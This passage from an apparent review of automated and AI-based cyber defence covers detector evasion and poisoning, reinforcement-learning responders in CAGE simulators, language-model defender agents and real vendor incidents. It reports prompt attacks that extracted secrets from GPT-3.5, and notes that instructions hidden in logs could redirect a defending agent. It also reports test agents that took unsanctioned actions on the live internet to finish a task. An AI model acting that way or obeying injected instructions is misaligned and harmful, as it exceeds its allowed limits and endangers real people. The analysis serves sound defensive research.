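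Newer scanners can produce many false alarms on unfamiliar material. *MalTool* (2026) reports a test on harmless tools made for language-model agents. In most categories, two recent scanners, from Tencent and AntGroup, flagged from 30 to over 50 per cent of these tools. VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus engines, flagged none. Two researchers inspected 200 of the flagged tools and found no explicit malicious behaviour. If either scanner had blocked every tool it flagged, users would have lost about a third to a half of the legitimate tools in most categories.

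A detector's confidence score also does not reliably show which verdicts are wrong. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) compared ways of recognising doubtful verdicts when Android malware changes. In some settings, a simple confidence score did as well as or better than more complex methods, and good results in offline tests did not always last. This is a problem for any owner who enforces only high-confidence verdicts.

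### Evasion and poisoning

In an evasion attack, someone alters a malicious file so that a detector accepts it. *REPLICANT* (2026) tested such attacks over a three-year period on detectors that were also ageing. Programs that had learned to alter malware evaded the undefended detectors in 99.9 per cent of attempts with full access to the detectors' internals, and in 93.9 per cent without it.

The experiment also showed that a defence against ageing does little against evasion. Regular retraining on newly labelled files raised the detectors' average F1 on unaltered files from 0.27 to 0.50, but attackers with full access still succeeded in 98 per cent of attempts. Training on altered malware reduced evasion almost to zero, but raised average F1 only to 0.30. Combining the two methods helped the detectors age better than training on altered malware alone, but about 20 per cent of evasion attempts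 succeeded. An owner whose detector has kept up well with new malware therefore knows little about how it would withstand a deliberate attack. The low evasion rates also apply only to the attacks tested, and Hoffman's evidence suggests that training on altered malware can leave other weaknesses.

Attackers can also manipulate language models by placing misleading instructions in the text they read. Evertz and colleagues told several models to keep a secret and then tried 16 kinds of attack to extract it. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the secret in 4.6 per cent of attempts and a later version in 16.1 per cent. The models were not acting as detectors, so these rates do not apply directly to detection, but they show that a model's resistance to manipulation can get worse after an update.

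In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes what a detector learns by influencing its training data, which is easiest when the detector keeps learning from live traffic. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) studied a detector that treats traffic as normal if it is close enough to the average of past traffic. An attacker can shift that average gradually, which is the danger Axelsson noted. The paper proves a limit on how far the average can move. The limit depends on the attacker's share of the traffic and the highest false positive rate the operator will tolerate. An operator who can estimate that share can therefore work out the worst case in advance, but the proof covers only this simple type of detector.

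### Making detectors block harmless material

An attacker can also try to make a detector flag something innocent. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) tested this with altered but harmless Windows programs. These programs fooled detectors about as effectively as disguised malware did, and they had more influence than altered malware when used to poison the training data.

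The possible damage grows with the detector's authority to act. A poisoned detector that only sends alerts wastes analysts' time. One that can quarantine files might remove a common program from every machine in the company, without the attacker needing to break into any of them. The 2025 paper is, by its own account, the first to compare the two kinds of altered file, so there is little other evidence on how easily attackers could do this to a commercial product.

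Attackers do not always need to fool the learned component. *On The Vulnerability of Anti-Malware Solutions to DNS Attacks* (2021) describes an experiment on Nessus Professional, a commercial scanner that checked files against an online database. By falsifying the database's answers, the researchers made the scanner report every file as malicious, including parts of the Chrome browser. They had to interfere with the scanner's network traffic but did not touch the files or any trained model, so retraining could not have fixed the problem. The scanner only issued warnings, but a product that quarantined files based on the same answers would have disabled the browser.

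### From datasets to live networks

The way researchers label apps for these datasets makes the detection task easier. The two *TESSERACT* studies and *LAMDA* counted an app as malicious if at least four antivirus engines flagged it and as harmless if none did. They discarded apps flagged by one to three engines, about 13 per cent of the archive at the time of the first study. A detector in use has to judge such uncertain cases, and Arp and colleagues advise against removing them from a test. Malware that no engine recognises counts as harmless in these datasets, so a detector that caught it would be marked as raising a false alarm.

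Reliable labels also arrive late. Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that antivirus verdicts on an app take about a year to settle. Researchers can wait for settled verdicts, but a company that uses a detector to block apps today cannot use them to measure this month's error rate until next year.

Many datasets are also too small or too uniform to represent a real network. Arp and colleagues recommend deploying a detector to expose problems that do not appear in laboratory data, though they accept that privacy and ethics often prevent this. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that no evaluation method can recover dates missing from a dataset, so nobody can use undated data to measure how a detector's performance decays over time.

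Tests on even a large, well-dated collection give every error the same weight. They show that a detector wrongly flagged a file, but not how much harm blocking that file would have done. The recorded events, whether harmless or malicious, also stay the same whatever the detector decides. On a live network, an employee who loses access may borrow a colleague's account, which could look like an intrusion. Running a detector on live traffic with enforcement switched off would show how often it flags ordinary work, but not how people respond once the blocking starts.

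## Experiments on learned responders

Because a responder's actions change what happens next, researchers train and test responders in simulated networks, where scripted attackers and simulated users react to the defence. Trained responders easily beat simple rules in these simulations, but their behaviour depends heavily on details of the network, the attacker and the reward.

### How a simulated network trains a responder

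CybORG is a simulator that treats network defence as a turn-based game. It is the basis of the CAGE challenges, a series of public contests supported by a research partnership between the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Many later studies reuse the second contest, CAGE 2. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) describes its network of 13 machines. Five are users' computers, four (including the defender's own) form an enterprise section, and four form an operational section, which contains the server the attacker wants to disrupt. Firewalls force the attacker to take over a user's computer first, then an enterprise server, and then the operational server.

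On each turn the defender receives 52 bits of information, four for each machine. This information is imperfect because simulated users set off false alarms and some of the attacker's moves set off no alarm. The defender can do nothing, monitor the network, analyse one machine, remove malicious programs from it, restore it to a clean state, or set up a decoy, which is a fake service meant to delay and expose an attacker. Counting each choice of machine and decoy separately, the defender has 145 possible actions. Restoring is the most disruptive because the machine is out of service while it happens.

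The contest uses two active attackers, both scripted. BLine knows the layout and heads straight for the operational server. Meander has to explore, and takes over each section before moving to the next.

An untrained responder acts more or less at random. After each batch of games, the training algorithm raises the probability of actions that led to better results than expected and lowers the probability of the others. Most of the experiments below use PPO, an algorithm that limits how much each update can change these probabilities. Training can take millions of turns, but the six trained responders timed in *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) took between 0.3 and 28 milliseconds per decision, so computing time is no obstacle to using them.

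### What the CAGE 2 reward encourages

The defender loses points on every turn, and a perfect game scores zero. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, write the reward for one turn as

reward = −0.1 × (h − 1) − s − r − 10 × i,

where h is the number of ordinary machines the attacker controls and s is the number of servers it controls. The value of r is 1 if the defender restores a machine on that turn, and i is 1 if the attacker carries out its final, disruptive action. One compromised machine goes uncounted, presumably the attacker's starting point.

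The defender loses 0.1 points for each turn an intruder spends on a user's computer, so wiping and restoring the computer directly makes up for its penalty only if it keeps the intruder out for more than ten turns. On a server, the same action makes up for its penalty after one turn. The reward therefore favours leaving intruders on users' computers and wiping servers, although the attacker gets in through users' computers.

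Bates and colleagues trained 25 responders on this reward and had each play 1,000 games of 100 turns against BLine. On average, the responders restored a machine 86 times per game. About 57 of these restores were on enterprise servers and only 16 on users' computers. A responder that wiped machines this often in a real company would probably do more damage than most intruders.

The reward doesn't make this behaviour inevitable. The same responders scored about −99 per game, whereas the best responder in Wolk and colleagues' study scored −11.5 against the same attacker in games of the same length. Each restore takes a point off the score, so that responder can't have averaged more than about 11.5 restores per game. The two teams used different versions of the simulator, but the newer one is meant to behave identically except for bug fixes. An owner who knew the exact reward would therefore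 still not have known whether to expect 86 restores or fewer than a dozen.

A responder may also neglect whatever the reward leaves out. Mujtaba and colleagues added three important servers to CAGE 2 (a database, a public-facing server and one that checks logins) and excluded them from the reward. Responders trained on this reward protected the operational server and scored well, but the three added servers suffered about as much damage as they did under a defender that only watched. This is unsurprising, since the researchers left the servers out deliberately, but an owner could not have detected the neglect from the score alone.

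Adding a bonus for protecting the servers worked on the original network of 16 machines, where about 91 per cent of the responder's actions served the new goal. On larger networks, of up to 61 machines, the effect almost disappeared. The researchers suspect that the bonus became too rare a signal among so many more possible actions. Adjusting a trained policy's choices while it ran remained more effective on the larger networks.

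### Unfamiliar networks

Wolk and colleagues, a team at Apple, entered six responders in CAGE 2 and took second place. They then tested the responders on three altered networks without retraining them. In the first, they swapped the operating systems of four users' computers and changed the order in which the attacker discovers machines. In the second, they swapped the operating systems of two enterprise servers. In the third, they did not change the machines but gave the attacker extra routes between them.

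The table gives the total contest score for four of the six responders, which is the sum of their average scores against both attackers in games of 30, 50 and 100 turns. The averages come from 1,000 games per setting on the original network and 500 on each altered one. The last row shows the scores for a simple written rule that restores machines in response to the latest alerts.

| Responder | Original network | Users' computers changed | Servers changed | Extra routes |
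|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of many policies | −57 | −166 | −172 | −71 |
| One policy, trained in stages | −70 | −132 | −132 | −88 |
| One policy, attacker chosen at random in training | −73 | −95 | −166 | −74 |
| Separate policies for action and target | −120 | −177 | −256 | −117 |
| Written rule | −824 | about the same | about the same | about the same |

The responder that did best on the original network lost almost three times as many points after either change of operating system. Each bit of its input refers to one particular machine, so in training it had learned facts about individual machines, including which decoys work on them. Whether a decoy works depends on the operating system, so the ones it had learned to use no longer worked after the change.

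The vote of many policies performed best of the four on the original network, but two of the others outperformed it on both networks with changed operating systems. D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in image classifiers.

Wolk and colleagues consider the extra routes the most realistic change, because a defender usually knows what its machines run but not every path between them. That change did the least harm. They also note that even sophisticated organisations struggle to keep accurate records of their equipment, so mistakes like the other two could happen.

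The written rule's score hardly changed across the networks, so its owner could have predicted its results well. But it scored far worse than every trained responder, even on the networks where those responders did worst. A trained responder may therefore be the better choice on average for an owner who can tolerate the uncertainty. How much uncertainty is tolerable depends on what harm the lost points represent, and a contest score does not distinguish ten wiped computers from one disrupted factory.

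A more basic problem with the usual design is that a standard neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so a responder with four inputs per machine must be redesigned and retrained before it can accept a new laptop. In *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, Dudman and Bull (2025) tried to remove this limit. Their responder represents the computer network as a graph of connected machines and compresses the graph into a fixed-size summary. It then chooses among five general actions, such as re-imaging "the most compromised" machine, and ordinary code uses the alerts to work out which machine that is.

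Dudman and Bull tested the design in CAGE 4, a larger contest from 2024 in which five defenders each protect one part of a network. Four of the parts have up to 16 machines and the fifth has up to 48. Each type of responder played 100 games of 500 turns. Doing nothing scored −6,650 on average, and five standard responders, each trained for its own part, scored −2,825. Five of the new responders scored −2,773, which is practically the same. When Dudman and Bull trained a single new responder on all five parts and used a copy in each, the score improved to −2,048. The new responders acted on 6 to 7 per cent of turns, compared with about a third for the standard ones.

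One policy can therefore defend networks of different sizes. But the single responder trained on the same five parts it later defended, so the experiment doesn't show how it would do on an unfamiliar network. Results also varied a lot from game to game, with a standard deviation of 799 points for the single responder. If its scores were roughly normally distributed, it scored below the standard responders' average in about one game in six. This variation is between games played by a finished policy, and retraining from scratch could add more. Dudman and Bull also note that the best contest entries, which used hand-written rules or kept track of past observations and actions, scored higher than standard PPO.

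### Unfamiliar attackers

Wolk and colleagues also built RandomMeander, a less efficient version of the Meander attacker. Meander never attacks a machine it has already taken over, but RandomMeander may target any machine it knows about, so it wastes turns on machines it already controls.

Untrained defenders did better against RandomMeander, as expected against a slower attacker. The score for doing nothing improved from −972 to −794 over 1,000 games, and the written rule improved from −193 to −175. But of the six trained responders, only the weakest improved. The other five did worse, by between 11 and 65 per cent, with the strongest going from −19 to −27.

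RandomMeander's only other difference from Meander probably explains this. It will retake a machine after the defender has cleaned it, which the trained responders had never encountered. Most of them lost only about seven points, and all stayed far ahead of the written rule, so the percentages make the damage look larger than it was. It is more worrying that a clumsy attacker caused the damage by accident. Wolk and colleagues suggest that an untested strategy might do far better against their responders, and a real attacker would have a reason to look for one.

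The contest rewarded specialising in the two known attackers, BLine and Meander. The winning entry followed a design with one policy trained against each attacker and a third trained to choose between the two policies. It is unclear what such a responder would do against an attacker that resembles neither.

Two responders with similar scores may also defend in different ways. Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023) analysed the CAGE 2 entries in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* and found that different algorithms of the same class had learned diverse strategies, which also varied with the attacker. Kiely and colleagues, some of whom helped to create the contest, still concluded that reinforcement learning is a suitable candidate for autonomous defence. That conclusion is reasonable for performance in the contest, but it does little to help an operator who has to explain beforehand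 which machines the system may wipe.

### Experiments with different rewards

To help their new design learn, Dudman and Bull replaced the official CAGE 4 reward with a simpler one based on the number of intruders and the health of services in each defender's part of the network. The simpler reward did not penalise restoring a machine or directly measure whether users could reach the services they needed. When standard responders trained on it, their training curves rose and levelled off as they should, but they had learned to restore machines and block traffic more often. They scored −6,300 on the official reward, worse than acting at random (−5,150) and barely better than doing nothing.

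The same simple reward produced the study's best responder when Dudman and Bull combined it with their new design. How well a reward works therefore depends on the rest of the system, and an engineer who reviewed only the reward could not have predicted which result it would produce.

Bates and colleagues compared two kinds of reward more systematically. Dense rewards, like the one in CAGE 2, add up many small penalties on every turn. Sparse rewards depend only on a few clear outcomes. Their simplest sparse reward gives one point for each turn that ends with no machine compromised. In CAGE 2, the attacker must also still be confined to the users' section. They trained 25 responders for every combination of settings and tested each in 1,000 games.

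Part of the study used Yawning Titan, a more abstract simulator, with a chain of up to 50 machines. When the attacker moved first on each turn, all 25 responders trained on the simple sparse reward reached the best possible result, an average of 0.9 compromised machines. None of the 25 trained on a detailed dense reward did; they averaged 10 compromised machines, and the best averaged 1.9. An owner who trained only one responder on the dense reward could have got a fairly good one or a very poor one.

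The result in CAGE 2 was less clear. Responders trained on the simple sparse reward allowed an average of 1.29 compromised machines, compared with 1.41 for those trained on the standard reward. In the worst 5 per cent of results, however, they allowed 3.11, compared with 2.02. The attacker also disrupted the operational server roughly ten times as often under the sparse reward, though still in only about one game in four. But it gained privileged access to enterprise servers about once per game, compared with 22 times under the standard reward. Bates and colleagues prefer the sparse-reward outcome because it keeps intruders among the users' computers. A factory owner whose production depends on the operational server might reasonably prefer the standard reward. The researchers' general claim that sparse rewards lower risk therefore holds in Yawning Titan, but in CAGE 2 it fails on their own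 measure of the worst cases.

The paper also reports that sparse rewards led responders to use disruptive actions less, even without a penalty for them. In CAGE 2, the simple sparse reward reduced restores from 86 to 66 per 100-turn game, which is still a lot, and most of them were now on users' computers. In Yawning Titan, when the attacker moved first, responders trained on the same kind of reward restored a machine on every turn, while those trained on the detailed dense reward did so on 81 turns out of 100. When the defender moved first, the sparse reward led to decoys on 99 turns out of 100 and almost no restores. Responders may thus use an action that carries no penalty rarely or constantly, depending on what else works.

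In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the rewards for a defender in Cyberwheel, a simulator. The defender protects a 15-machine network and can only place a decoy, remove one or do nothing. The simulator's original reward, based on expert advice, deducted 20 points for each decoy. The researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to make the defender more "proactive". Its new reward gave 20 points for each decoy, plus 2 more on later turns. After a further request, the model produced a compromise that deducted 5 points for a decoy and also penalised doing nothing.

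The model also wrote new penalties for the attacker's actions, meant to represent an "aggressive" or a "stealthy" opponent. With the first new reward, the share of turns the responder spent placing decoys rose from 35 per cent under the stealthy penalties to 39.5 per cent under the aggressive ones. With the compromise reward, it fell from 34 per cent to 22 per cent.

Rewarding the defender for using decoys didn't produce the best defence. Mukherjee and colleagues measured how many turns passed before the attacker first did real damage, leaving out the quickest 5 per cent of games. Under the stealthy penalties, defenders trained with the compromise reward held the attacker off for 18 turns, compared with 13 for those trained with the decoy reward. Under the aggressive penalties, the figures were 15 and 12. Under the original penalties, the expert reward did best, with 15 turns compared with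 11 for each of the other two.

These differences are weak evidence. Each figure comes from 50 games, so it depends on the two or three quickest attacks. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that a defender should switch responders according to the type of attacker, but the attacker followed the same script in every game. Only the penalties differed, so the experiment does not test how any responder would cope with an attacker that behaved more stealthily.

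### Language models as defenders

*COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents as defenders on emulated networks. Emulation is closer to a real network than simulation is, because virtual machines run the real software of firewalls, routers and computers, and every action consists of real commands. After an attack, one agent proposes a countermeasure, a second turns it into commands, and a third criticises the commands and sends them back for revision. The system then repeats the attack to see whether the countermeasure works. All the agents used GPT-5.4 mini, a small model from OpenAI.

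A countermeasure counted as a success if the repeated attack completed a smaller share of its steps and the compromised machine could still reach another machine and a website. The researchers tried four attacks on three networks, repeating each combination five times, and collected 1,782 countermeasures in 179 runs. A single agent doing all three jobs succeeded with 10.7 per cent of its countermeasures. Separate agents without revision succeeded with 38.6 per cent, and the full team with 46.7 per cent.

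Repeating the runs mattered because the agents' output varied, while the attack script behaves the same way each time on a given network. A run allowed up to ten countermeasures, and none of them worked in 22 per cent of the single agent's runs and 2 per cent of the full team's. The full team's success rate was 60 per cent against an intruder spreading to other machines, but 27 per cent against one that smuggled data out inside requests for website addresses.

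The critic raised the success rate but made the team more disruptive. Twelve per cent of the full team's countermeasures failed the connectivity test, compared with about 6 per cent without revision. Frydman and colleagues explain that the critic's stronger measures sometimes cut off legitimate traffic while still blocking the attack.

Many of the failures looked like sound security practice. Only 6 per cent of the full team's 139 attempts to filter network traffic succeeded, compared with 63 per cent of its 341 attempts to tighten settings on individual computers. The filtering rules were usually valid, but an agent might put one on a device that the attacker's traffic never crossed, or place a "deny" rule after an "allow" rule that had already let the traffic through. The critic could not tell from the commands where the traffic went. A person approving the same commands could easily make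 the same mistake.

The measure of success is also generous, because a countermeasure that stopped one step of an attack could count as a success even if the attacker still reached the goal. Some countermeasures removed permission to run common programs such as curl, which fetches data from the web. Legitimate software may need those programs, and two connectivity tests might not reveal the problem. Frydman and colleagues do not propose letting the agents change a live network, and they leave the final decision to engineers. The system takes about two minutes per countermeasure, so it is better suited to strengthening a network after an attack than to stopping one in progress.

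Logs contain text that outsiders partly control, such as file names, web addresses and attempted usernames. An attacker could hide misleading instructions in this text, like those Evertz and colleagues tried on language models. A defending agent that followed them might ignore the attacker's machine or isolate a healthy server. Frydman and colleagues excluded attacks on the agents from their study, and their attacker knew nothing about the system, so the 46.7 per cent success rate was measured against an attacker who was not trying to fool the agent.

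### From simulation to real networks

Researchers use simulation because practising on real systems is slow and risky. Wolk and colleagues cite an experiment in which one game on a small emulated network took 20 to 30 minutes. At that speed, a million games played one after another would take 38 to 57 years. Simulators are much faster because they leave out details, some of which affect how well people can predict a policy's behaviour.

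One of them is timing. In CAGE 2 the attacker and the defender take turns in a fixed order, and the simulator calculates the score at the end of each turn. A responder that always cleans up immediately can therefore get a perfect score even if the attacker keeps breaking in. In the Yawning Titan games where the attacker moved first, responders scored 100 out of 100 under the simple sparse reward, although the attacker had controlled a machine during nine turns out of ten. Bates and colleagues noticed this only because they also counted compromised machines in the middle of each turn.

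Results on the 50-machine network became much worse under every reward when the order of moves was unpredictable, as it would be with a real attacker. The reward that did best in that test, which adds a penalty when every machine is compromised, produced responders that allowed an average of 18 compromised machines. The best single responder allowed 0.94, so the same training method produced both an almost perfect defence and some very bad ones.

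Actions also take time. In CAGE 2, restoring a machine interrupts its service for one turn. In CAGE 4, which is more realistic, a restore takes five turns, and the defender cannot start another action until it finishes. Dudman and Bull had to change how their responders trained because the simulator silently ignored any order given during that time, which would have misled the responders about what their actions achieve.

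When a policy in a simulator blocks traffic, the traffic stops because the programmers defined the action that way. On a network with real equipment, a correct decision can have no effect, as the failed filtering rules in the COHORT experiment show. Simulators also cannot reveal the side effects of real configuration changes, as Frydman and colleagues point out. A responder's score in CybORG is therefore a poor guide to the harm that a badly executed block could do.

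Newer simulators are closing some of these gaps. PrimAITE, from the UK's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme, adds more realistic network behaviour, attack techniques and patterns of everyday use. CAGE 4 penalises the defender when simulated users cannot reach the services they need. Emulation closes more of the gaps, but the emulated COHORT networks had no Windows computers and no realistic volume of traffic, and their attackers could not change plans in response to the defence.

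Dudman and Bull propose testing their responder next on an emulated network with a real intrusion detection system, where it would only advise a human operator. Such a trial would show how the policy handles real alerts and whether people find its advice useful. Wolk and colleagues also want any responder that organisations deploy to be compared with human operators. None of the experiments described here made that comparison, so they cannot show whether a trained responder would wipe the wrong server more or less often than a human analyst would.

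## The record of deployed systems

Automated defences have been acting on live systems for years, and some of their mistakes are public. Most of the record consists of short notices that vendors send to customers when one error affects many of them. Microsoft appears in most of the cases below, but it runs one of the largest email services and journalists follow its notices closely, so this doesn't mean that its filters are worse than other vendors'.

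### Learned mail filters

On 22 April 2025, Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, began marking legitimate messages as spam, especially those with links to Adobe's website. Microsoft said a machine-learning model had misclassified them "due to their similarity to email messages used in spam attacks". According to TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*, the problem lasted about 50 hours, until 24 April. Digitpatrox's *Microsoft fixes machine learning bug flagging Adobe emails as spam* adds that Microsoft didn't disclose how many users or which regions it affected.

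Microsoft's explanation does little to help predict the next error. Nearly every legitimate message that a spam filter stops resembles spam in some way, and Microsoft didn't say which resemblance caused the error.

The error also exposed sensitive data outside the mail service, which Microsoft could not undo by releasing the blocked messages. Defender flagged links to documents stored with Adobe as malicious, and users sent the documents to ANY.RUN, a service that opens suspicious files to see what they do. ANY.RUN told its followers that it had received more than a thousand files containing sensitive data from hundreds of companies and was making the analyses private to stop leaks.

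Microsoft's repair on 24 April included changes to the model's logic that were meant to prevent such misclassifications. The next morning, a model in the same service began moving messages from Gmail accounts to the junk folder. Digitpatrox's *Microsoft fixes Exchange Online bug flagging Gmail emails as spam* quotes Microsoft giving almost the same explanation as before. BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025) reports that by 1 May, about six days after the problem began, Microsoft had gone back to an earlier version of the model. Microsoft again did not say how many users were affected.

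It is unclear whether the first repair caused the second error, but the return to an earlier version suggests that an update was at fault. The error also affected mail from Gmail, a common sender. Underspecification can cause unexpected errors like this, but an outsider can't confirm that explanation without knowing what Microsoft tested.

### Written rules and unclear causes

The following year, a written rule caused a longer disruption than either of the learned filters had. Exchange Online quarantined legitimate messages as phishing (fraudulent mail that tries to trick people into giving away passwords) for seven and a half days, from 5 to 12 February 2026. Microsoft's notice to customers, *EX1227432* (2026), attributes this to an updated rule for judging web addresses. Microsoft later explained that a logic error in the rule had flagged thousands of legitimate addresses and that further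 bugs had delayed the return to the old version, according to *Microsoft: Anti-phishing rules mistakenly blocked emails, Teams messages* (2026). Although engineers can read and correct a written rule, the correction doesn't help users until it reaches the servers.

Rankiteo's *Microsoft Exchange Online Erroneously Flags Legitimate Emails as Phishing* (2026), an entry on an incident-tracking site, attributes the same disruption to "an overly aggressive machine learning model", but Microsoft's own account mentions only rules. A count of machine learning failures based on such secondary reports could therefore be too high.

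Another mistake changed customers' computers. Windows uses root certificates to identify the organisations it trusts to vouch for websites and software. After an update on 30 April 2026, Defender began flagging two DigiCert root certificates as malware. In *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*, Underhill (2026) reports that Defender removed certificates from some machines and that Microsoft had fixed the fault by 4 May. In DigiCert's statement, *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware*, Hanspal (2026) attributes the fault to Microsoft's detection logic and says that updating Defender should restore the missing certificates automatically.

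According to Notebookcheck, the update matched the certificates' hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and in practice no two different files share one. A rule that looks for a particular hash is about as predictable as a detector can be, since it will flag only that file. But this rule contained the wrong hashes, and Microsoft sent it to a very large number of machines. The number of machines that lost a certificate is unknown.

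In two other cases, Microsoft's description doesn't show whether a learned component was involved. On 5 September 2025, an anti-spam service wrongly flagged web addresses contained within other addresses. Microsoft's *MO1148487* (2025) reports over 6,000 wrongly flagged addresses. Users couldn't open the links in email or in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program, and administrators received false alerts about people who had clicked them. IsDown's *Outage in Microsoft 365* (2025) reproduces an update from four days later, in which Microsoft called the service healthy but was still dealing with lingering effects.

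On 2 September 2026, Microsoft Defender blocked links to Google. BleepingComputer reported that Microsoft attributed this to "an inaccurate security classification", which could mean a model's verdict, a faulty rule or a wrong entry in a list. TechSpot (2026) reports that the problem lasted about seven and a half hours. That figure is uncertain because TechSpot says it was fixed at 10:17 UTC, while BleepingComputer says Microsoft first acknowledged it at 10:30.

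### Locked accounts

Being locked out of an account often stops someone from working, while being unable to open a link usually does not. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reports that in April 2025, administrators at various organisations found many accounts locked after alerts about leaked passwords. Some of these accounts had passwords used nowhere else. Administrators suspected the cause was MACE Credential Revocation, a new feature of Microsoft's Entra ID login service that passes on warnings about leaked passwords.

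*An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) is by a writer whose own account was among those locked and who had never come across the MACE feature. Records showed that an automatic Microsoft process had added it to the writer's organisation at 05:00 on Saturday 19 April.

Microsoft gave a different explanation, which SOCRadar (2025) summarises. Microsoft said its systems had mistakenly stored users' login tokens, the short-lived codes that keep people signed in, and that these tokens then became invalid, which triggered the alerts and lockouts. It said this affected a "small percentage" of users between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on 20 April, although the first-hand account dates from the day before. It is not clear how long users took to get back in.

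That explanation involves no learned component. One part of Microsoft's system treated a change in another part as evidence of an attack, much as in the earlier example of the firewall and the backup program.

### Faulty updates with a wide reach

Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, uses a learned model to estimate whether each visitor is a person or a program. Its customers can block visitors based on the resulting score. On 18 November 2025, the system around this model brought down much of Cloudflare's network.

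Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions. The model relies on a file that lists its inputs, and Cloudflare generates a new version every five minutes. After the change, the database returned duplicate entries, so the list grew from about 60 inputs to more than the software's limit of 200. On newer servers the software crashed, and visitors to customers' websites saw an error page. Older servers kept running but gave all traffic a score of zero, so websites that blocked bots also turned away many real people. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and every service had recovered in less than six. Cloudflare did not say how many users were affected but called it its worst outage since 2019.

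The fault that day was in the ordinary software that supplied the learned model's inputs, and the model itself did not misclassify anyone. But the fault spread partly because the model depends on fresh data. Cloudflare updates the file often because attackers keep changing their methods, and this rapid distribution carried the oversized file across its network.

The fault was also hard to diagnose. At first only part of the database had changed, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing. Cloudflare's engineers suspected a large attack, just as the analysts in Enriquez's case had mistaken their own defence for an intruder.

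The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 did far more damage, and again no learned component was at fault. CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs deep inside Windows, where a serious error can crash the whole computer. That day the company sent a file describing suspicious behaviour for Falcon to look for. The file required 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing one, it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed.

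CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then many computers could no longer start normally, so they could not receive the correction. Staff often had to repair them one by one over several days. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers. A detector that wrongly isolated one machine in a thousand would have to run on 8.5 billion machines to take that many offline.

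The table compares the nine cases in order of date.

| Case | Known extent | Time to reversal | Learned component at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike crash, July 2024 | 8.5 million computers | 78 minutes to withdraw the file; days to repair machines | No |
| Entra lockouts, April 2025 | "Small percentage" of users | Not stated; alerts lasted about five hours | Apparently not |
| Adobe mail, April 2025 | "Some users" | About 50 hours | Yes |
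| Gmail messages, April 2025 | Not disclosed | About six days | Yes |
| Links within links, September 2025 | Over 6,000 addresses | Still not closed after four days | Unclear |
| Cloudflare outage, November 2025 | Most of its core traffic | About three hours for most traffic | No, but its input file was |
| Phishing rule, February 2026 | Thousands of addresses | Seven and a half days | No |
| DigiCert certificates, April 2026 | Two certificates; number of machines unknown | About four days | Apparently not |
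| Google links, September 2026 | Not disclosed | About seven and a half hours | Unclear |

In these cases, the damage depended more on how far a faulty update spread and what the software could do to a machine than on whether the faulty component used machine learning. CrowdStrike's error did so much damage because one file reached millions of computers within minutes and ran with enough access to crash them.

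This doesn't make learned components safer than written rules. The two clear failures of learned components involved mail filters, whose mistakes are fairly easy to reverse. If a vendor let a learned detector isolate machines, and an update led it to treat a common Windows program as malware, it could cut off millions of computers too.

### Language models in government defence

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, published in June 2026, describes a UK government trial of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Nine government organisations spent a month using the models to look for weaknesses in their own software, in weekly sessions with specialists from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The models examined code that was already public.

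Each team built its own tools. One passed the code through six language-model agents in turn, each checking the previous one's work. In one case, an agent downgraded a finding after establishing that a backup mechanism existed. A team member then checked every line and decided what to escalate. A second team ran conventional scanners first, then had models follow up the results and work out how an attacker might combine several weaknesses. A third turned an earlier audit of hundreds of services into five reusable sets of instructions for Anthropic's Claude.

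The teams reported 407 findings and spent £13,000 using the models, or about £32 per finding, excluding staff time. One serious flaw would have let an outsider run code on a government project's build system by posting a specially written comment. Departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited them. Some of the findings were already known, and other protections covered them.

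The centre published no count of false findings or flaws that the models missed, so the trial provides no error rate. The centre reported that agents produced possible findings far faster than people could check them, and that badly planned runs wasted money on code of little importance. It credited the best results mainly to giving models narrow tasks within a structured process, and found that many leading models performed about equally well.

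No model in the trial blocked traffic, locked an account or isolated a machine. A false finding wasted some of a specialist's time, which is less harmful than cutting somebody off from the network by wrongly isolating their machine. The trial is therefore good evidence that models can help defenders find weaknesses, but it provides little evidence about whether to let them enforce anything.

AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) covers 122 runs of a test in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in all on the live internet, targeting real people and organisations. AISI found no resulting harm. These were test agents, not defensive products, and AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off filters against misuse.

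The result cannot serve as a failure rate for defensive agents, because 17 of the 19 actions came from a single model and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Some runs also had faulty instructions that made the challenge look impossible to solve within its limits. But the agents took these actions to complete their assigned task, and AISI's staff learned of them only when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. The NCSC responded by calling for real-time oversight of such systems.

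### Gaps in the record

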